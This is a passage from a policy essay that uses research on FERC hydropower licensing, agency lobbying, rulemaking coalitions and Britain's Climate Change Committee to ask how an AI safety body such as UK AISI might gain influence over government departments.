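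Neither this research nor the wider research on lobbying covers AI safety bodies. Most of it is American, and nearly all the decisions studied were public. The results should therefore apply better to a health or transport regulator than to an intelligence agency.

### What the 1986 law changed

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decides whether a company or city utility may run a hydropower dam, and on what terms. A dam can dry out a stretch of river, kill young fish in its turbines and stop adult fish from reaching their breeding grounds. Federal and state wildlife agencies therefore ask FERC to attach conditions to licences, such as a minimum flow of water. These conditions usually cost the dam's owner money or reduce the electricity it can generate. Until the mid-1980s FERC mostly wanted to approve and renew licences quickly, and the congressional committees that oversaw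 it encouraged this.

Congress responded with the Electric Consumers Protection Act of 1986. Wood (2022), in testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, quotes the Act's requirement that FERC give "equal consideration" to power and to other values, including wildlife and recreation. FERC must weigh these other values seriously, but the law does not require it to divide use of the river equally between them and power.

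The Act also gave more weight to the wildlife agencies' recommendations. FERC must include them in the licence unless it finds that they conflict with the purposes of the Federal Power Act, according to a summary by the Natural Heritage Institute. If FERC disagrees with a recommendation, it must try to settle the matter with the agency, and if it still refuses it must publish its reasons. The transportation secretary must also give the accident board reasons for rejecting its recommendations, but the wildlife agencies' recommendations take effect by default.

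A separate and older power covers fishways, such as ladders that let salmon climb past a dam. FERC must include any fishway that the interior or commerce secretary prescribes. Marten Law's *Hydropower relicensing set to triple, prompting push for reform* compares this with the power of agencies that manage federal land. Together, these rules give different agencies very different degrees of control:

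| Request | Who can make it | What FERC must do |
|---|---|---|
| General recommendation about the river | Federal and state agencies, affected tribes | Take it into account |
| Recommendation to protect fish and wildlife | Federal and state wildlife agencies | Adopt it, or publish reasons for refusing |
| Fishway | Interior or commerce secretary | Include it |
| Condition to protect a federal reservation, such as a national forest | The agency that manages the reservation | Include it |

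The powers over fishways and federal reservations come close to direct authority, because an agency outside FERC decides part of the licence. They can also give an owner reason to remove a dam, because at some older dams a fishway costs more than demolition.

### A licence on the McKenzie River

The Eugene Water and Electric Board, a city utility in Oregon, needed a new licence for its hydropower project on the McKenzie River. According to the appeals court's ruling in *American Rivers v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, the licence that FERC issued reflected many of the concerns behind the 1986 law. The licence required the utility to build several new facilities and take other measures to protect fish passing through the project.

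Whether FERC can refuse a request at such a dam depends on the request's legal category. If a wildlife agency asks for more water in the river below the dam, that is a recommendation, and FERC can consider whether it conflicts with the purposes of the Federal Power Act, which include generating electricity. FERC may adopt the full flow, agree a smaller one with the agency, or refuse and publish its reasons. But if the commerce secretary prescribes a salmon ladder, FERC has to include it even if it thinks the money would be better spent elsewhere.

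FERC had rejected some fishway requirements for the McKenzie project because it did not regard them as fishways. American Rivers, a conservation group, challenged the licence. In 1999 the court ruled that FERC could not reject the secretaries' requirements or move them into a weaker category. It sided with FERC on the ordinary recommendations, leaving FERC the final say over how to use them.

The wildlife agencies benefited here from having a conservation group as an ally. The group could sue, whereas one federal agency may hesitate to take another to court. It could also read the licence and the reasons for it, because both were public.

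### More conditions, and some rival explanations

DeShazo and Freeman (2005), in *Public Agencies As Lobbyists*, analysed the environmental conditions that FERC attached to licences before and after the 1986 law. They found that FERC consistently imposed more conditions afterwards, on both new licences and renewals. The increase coincided with greater participation by the wildlife agencies.

They concluded from this that if a department neglects one of its goals, Congress can authorise another agency to lobby it on behalf of that goal. This may be easier than changing the department's culture, because the lobbying agency already has staff who care about the neglected goal and know how to measure it. Wildlife biologists had good reason to find out how many fish a dam was killing, while FERC had some reason to avoid finding out.

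Moore, Maclin and Kershner (2001), in *Testing theories of agency behavior*, studied 933 individual recommendations that wildlife agencies made on 72 projects FERC relicensed between 1980 and 1996. They modelled the two stages in which FERC considered each recommendation. The 1986 law substantially changed FERC's decisions, while the arrival of the Clinton administration had a mixed effect. This is some support for putting an advisory body's rights into a statute, although it comes from one commission and one change of administration.

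The law and the new administration also affected how many recommendations the agencies made, which complicates the measurement. Suppose an agency makes ten recommendations under the old law and FERC adopts five. Under the new law the agency expects FERC to be more receptive, so it makes 16, and FERC adopts eight. The licence now has three more conditions, but the acceptance rate is still 50 per cent, so the rate alone would not show that the law had any effect.

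Counting licence conditions has a different weakness, because a requirement to put up a warning sign can count as much as a requirement to build a salmon ladder. The count also doesn't show whether more fish survived.

The most serious problem is that the new law covered the whole country, so researchers had no similar group of dams still under the old rules. Other things were also changing. In 1984 the Supreme Court had upheld the power to set conditions on federal reservations, and in 1994 it strengthened the states' power to protect water quality at dams. *The Decline of the Hydropower Czar and the Rise of Agency Pluralism* treats such rulings as an important part of the shift from one dominant commission to several agencies that share control. DeShazo and Freeman left the effects of litigation out of their analysis. Public concern about the environment, which helped to produce the 1986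 law, could also have influenced FERC directly.

National results may also hide large local differences. Grandy and Hiatt, who studied approvals of new hydropower plants from 1978 to 2014, report that restrictions by state agencies led to significant variation between states.

The 1986 law probably still deserves much of the credit. Two research teams used different methods and both found a change in FERC's decisions, and the law directly changed what FERC had to do. It is harder to say how much of the increase the law caused.

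### How the wildlife agencies can still lose

Wildlife agencies can't use their right to influence hydropower licences when a project doesn't need one. In 1993 the National Marine Fisheries Service and two wildlife groups wanted FERC to take jurisdiction over Guy Carlson's project because it blocked migrating fish. FERC refused, holding that the project was a purely local activity. A national security exclusion can likewise leave an AI safety body without influence before anyone considers the merits of its advice.

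An agency can also give up its own position. On 29 January 2018 the US Fish and Wildlife Service recommended river flows for the lower Tuolumne River in California. On 1 October it withdrew the recommendation and accepted the flows that the operators of the Don Pedro Reservoir wanted. The California Sportfishing Protection Alliance reports that the operators and their lobbyists had met senior Trump administration officials in Washington that spring. The alliance has an interest in the dispute because it campaigns for more water in the river, and the sequence does not prove that the meetings caused the reversal. But if an agency's political superiors withdraw its recommendation, FERC no longer has to respond to it.

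Strong powers also attract opponents. LPPC, a group of large public power utilities that own about a quarter of non-federal hydropower capacity, supports a bill that would limit conditions on fishways and federal reservations to a project's demonstrated effects. The bill targets the two kinds of condition that FERC cannot refuse, which suggests the utilities find them costly.

Agencies sometimes stop criticising one another. By 1972 this had happened among federal and state agencies that reviewed each other's water projects. Within a few years of becoming deeply involved in these reviews, they had reached accommodations that hid their main disagreements. An agency that expects to be ignored may decide that a public dispute is not worth the trouble.

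The dam results would apply fairly well to a civilian regulator that licenses AI products one at a time. A medicines agency, for example, could be required to adopt an AI safety body's test or publish its reasons for refusing. The results apply poorly to the NSA's decision about whether a model is dangerous enough to count as "covered", because that decision rests on classified tests and the executive order behind it gives nobody a right to sue. A duty to give reasons could still help if a congressional committee with access to classified information read the reasons, but the dam studies do not test that arrangement.

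Many American states have a consumer advocate, an office that represents households when a state commission sets electricity prices. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013) found that household rates were lower relative to other customers' rates in states with these advocates, so part of the gain may have come at the expense of businesses. States that create such offices may also already care more about household bills. The result is still consistent with the dam research, where the legislature also gave an office the job of speaking for a particular interest. An AI safety body has a harder job than a consumer advocate because its benefits are harder to see than a lower bill, and the public may never know that a test prevented an accident.

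### Powerful friends

Most advisory bodies lack the rights of the wildlife agencies, so they need allies. Mahoney and Baumgartner (2014), in *Partners in Advocacy*, studied how government officials come to lead one side of a policy dispute. A research team used interviews with lobbyists to build a random sample of 98 issues before the federal government between 1999 and 2002, then identified everyone who played an important part in each. They found 2,221 advocates on 214 sides, counting everyone who wanted the same outcome as one side, whether or not they worked together. Government officials made up 41 per cent of the advocates, so the sample includes disputes between parts of the government.

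In an earlier analysis of the same data, the side with more high-level officials won 78 per cent of the time, while the side with more campaign contributions won only half the time. Support from senior officials is clearly associated with success, but officials may also join a cause because they expect it to win.

Mahoney and Baumgartner therefore asked what attracted officials to a side. After allowing for other factors, they found that sides with White House support had 77 per cent more official allies. If a side would otherwise have had six officials, it would have about 11:

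6 × 1.77 ≈ 11

Party leaders in Congress had a similar association. The combined financial resources of everyone on a side did too, although a single organisation's contributions and lobbying budget made no clear difference. More news coverage was associated with slightly fewer official allies, perhaps because prominent issues are also controversial.

The researchers did not record when each ally joined. They believe outside groups usually recruited officials, but accept that some groups may have joined after powerful officials did. Similarly, the White House may have attracted other officials by giving its support, or it may have joined a cause that was already popular.

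The interviews show more clearly how these alliances worked. During the dispute over permanent trade relations with China, a business coalition met with legislators and divided up the members of Congress its companies would approach. The coalition also met regularly with White House staff. One participant said the White House could not ask the coalition to lobby, but the two sides shared information. An AI safety body's staff could similarly share test results if their superiors allowed it.

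Officials sometimes ask for lobbying more directly. The dissertation *Who Lobbies the Lobbyists* surveyed health lobbyists in 25 states about Medicaid, the state-administered public health insurance scheme for Americans on low incomes. It found that Medicaid officials routinely asked interest groups to help them influence legislation. They were more likely to ask lobbyists who agreed with them on the bill. Where the two sides agreed at least a little, officials in agencies with less capacity asked more often.

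That pattern makes sense for a small AI safety body, which has much to gain from a company's or a charity's staff. But the survey relied on lobbyists' accounts and measured requests for help, not whether the legislation changed. Its results on capacity were also preliminary. Medicaid officials can find natural allies among hospitals and patients' groups, whereas an AI safety body tests the companies that know most about its work. OpenAI defended the US centre in 2026, but there is no evidence that the centre asked it to.

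### Coalitions and letter-writing campaigns

American agencies usually have to publish a draft rule, invite comments and respond to the main points before they issue the final version. This gives researchers a large written record to compare.

Maraam Dwidar, the political scientist whose work on coalitions Grossmann reported, examined about 350 rules from some 90 federal agencies between 2005 and 2015. In her Niskanen Center interview, she said she removed headings and other routine text, then used plagiarism-detection software to find phrases shared by a coalition's comments and the final rule. She inferred more influence when the two shared more wording, after allowing for other factors.

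Coalitions of different types of organisation did significantly better. Her example was Sony and the American Civil Liberties Union. She found no similar advantage for coalitions that crossed party lines, included businesses or had more money. One possible reason is that an agency learns more from groups with different members and expertise than from similar groups.

Shared wording is an imperfect measure of influence. It misses cases where an agency adopts an idea in its own words, or where a private conversation changed the draft before publication. An agency and a coalition might also have borrowed the same phrase from an earlier document. The finding therefore only moderately supports the strategy of seeking varied allies, such as a hospital association and a software company, when an AI safety body tries to influence a public rule. It is much less relevant to military doctrine, which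 has no public comment period.

Departments can also make outside scrutiny harder. In the same programme, Rachel Augustine Potter reported that agencies wrote longer and less readable rules when interest groups were watching closely and a court challenge was likely. She had previously reviewed draft rules at the White House, where she found that the officials she oversaw chose carefully when to send her documents and how to frame them. A body with a right to be consulted therefore also needs to receive the draft early and have enough staff to read it, because three days is too little time to comment on several hundred pages.

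Mass campaigns look less promising than diverse coalitions. In *Policy Influence*, the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord used software to identify coalitions, then checked by hand, in a random sample of rules, whether each coalition got what it wanted. He found little evidence that mass campaigns directly increased a coalition's success. Members of Congress were more likely to get involved when campaigners mobilised the public, and coalitions with more legislators on their side did better. But public interest groups ran most of the mass campaigns, and legislators disproportionately supported coalitions led by businesses and other private interests.

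The weak direct effect does not prove that campaigns are useless, because groups choose when to launch them, partly based on how likely they think they are to win. If groups campaign mainly when they expect to lose, campaigns could have a low success rate even if they improve the groups' chances.

Researchers also disagree about how to judge a campaign. *Policy Influence* cites an earlier study of 22 environmental rules and 1,049 letter campaigns, which found that the Environmental Protection Agency paid more attention to detailed technical comments than to form letters. Judge-Lord objects that the two often come from the same organisation. The Sierra Club's lawyers may write a long technical comment while its campaigners collect thousands of signatures, and the signatures may help persuade the agency to consider the lawyers' comment. Judging the whole coalition, as he does, is more sensible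 because form letters are not meant to correct technical errors.

Legislators also need help to use the attention that a campaign brings. Hall and Miler argue that lobbyists lend their expertise to legislators who already agree with them, which makes it easier for those legislators to challenge an agency. Their evidence comes from a dispute over clean-air rules, and they acknowledge that a single case is not conclusive. An AI safety body may therefore achieve more with a clear briefing for a few sympathetic legislators than with thousands of letters, provided it is free to give such a briefing.

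### Britain's Climate Change Committee

The closest British equivalent to the dam rules is the Climate Change Act 2008, which set up an independent committee to advise on carbon budgets. These budgets limit the country's greenhouse gas emissions over five-year periods. The committee cannot give departments orders, but ministers must consider its advice before they set a budget and publish their reasons if they choose a different level. They must also respond to its annual progress reports to Parliament.

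Ministers set each of the first six budgets at the level the committee recommended. The duty to give reasons achieved less than this record suggests, because the Act's legally binding target for 2050 also limited ministers' choices, and the committee could anticipate what they would accept. The committee has also repeatedly told Parliament that the government's policies were not enough to meet the budgets. Agreeing to a national total does not oblige the transport or housing department to carry out an unpopular policy on the committee's timetable.

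The committee's influence is harder to measure than the wildlife agencies' because researchers have only one committee and a handful of budgets to study, whereas Moore and colleagues had hundreds of recommendations from before and after a change in the law. Counting how often MPs cite the committee would help to show whether it influences debate, but the debate itself may not change anything.

The committee is still a useful model for UK AISI, because both give technical advice to the British government while its departments hold the powers. The model fits civilian uses of AI best, because the committee relies on published emissions figures that anyone can check against a carbon budget.

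### What a comparable AI study would need

The dam research suggests a way to measure an AI safety body's influence. Suppose Parliament required health and transport regulators to give UK AISI reasoned replies, then extended the duty to other departments two years later. Researchers could compare the bodies that already had the duty with those that did not yet have it. This would address the main weakness of the dam studies, which had no comparison group still under the old rules.

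Researchers would need a few hundred recommendations, including UK AISI's private ones, and each department's plans from before it received the advice. They would also have to record how much each recommendation would cost, because a department may accept 20 cheap ones and refuse the important one. For defence and intelligence work, only researchers with security clearance could do this, though they might be able to publish totals without naming any model or operation.
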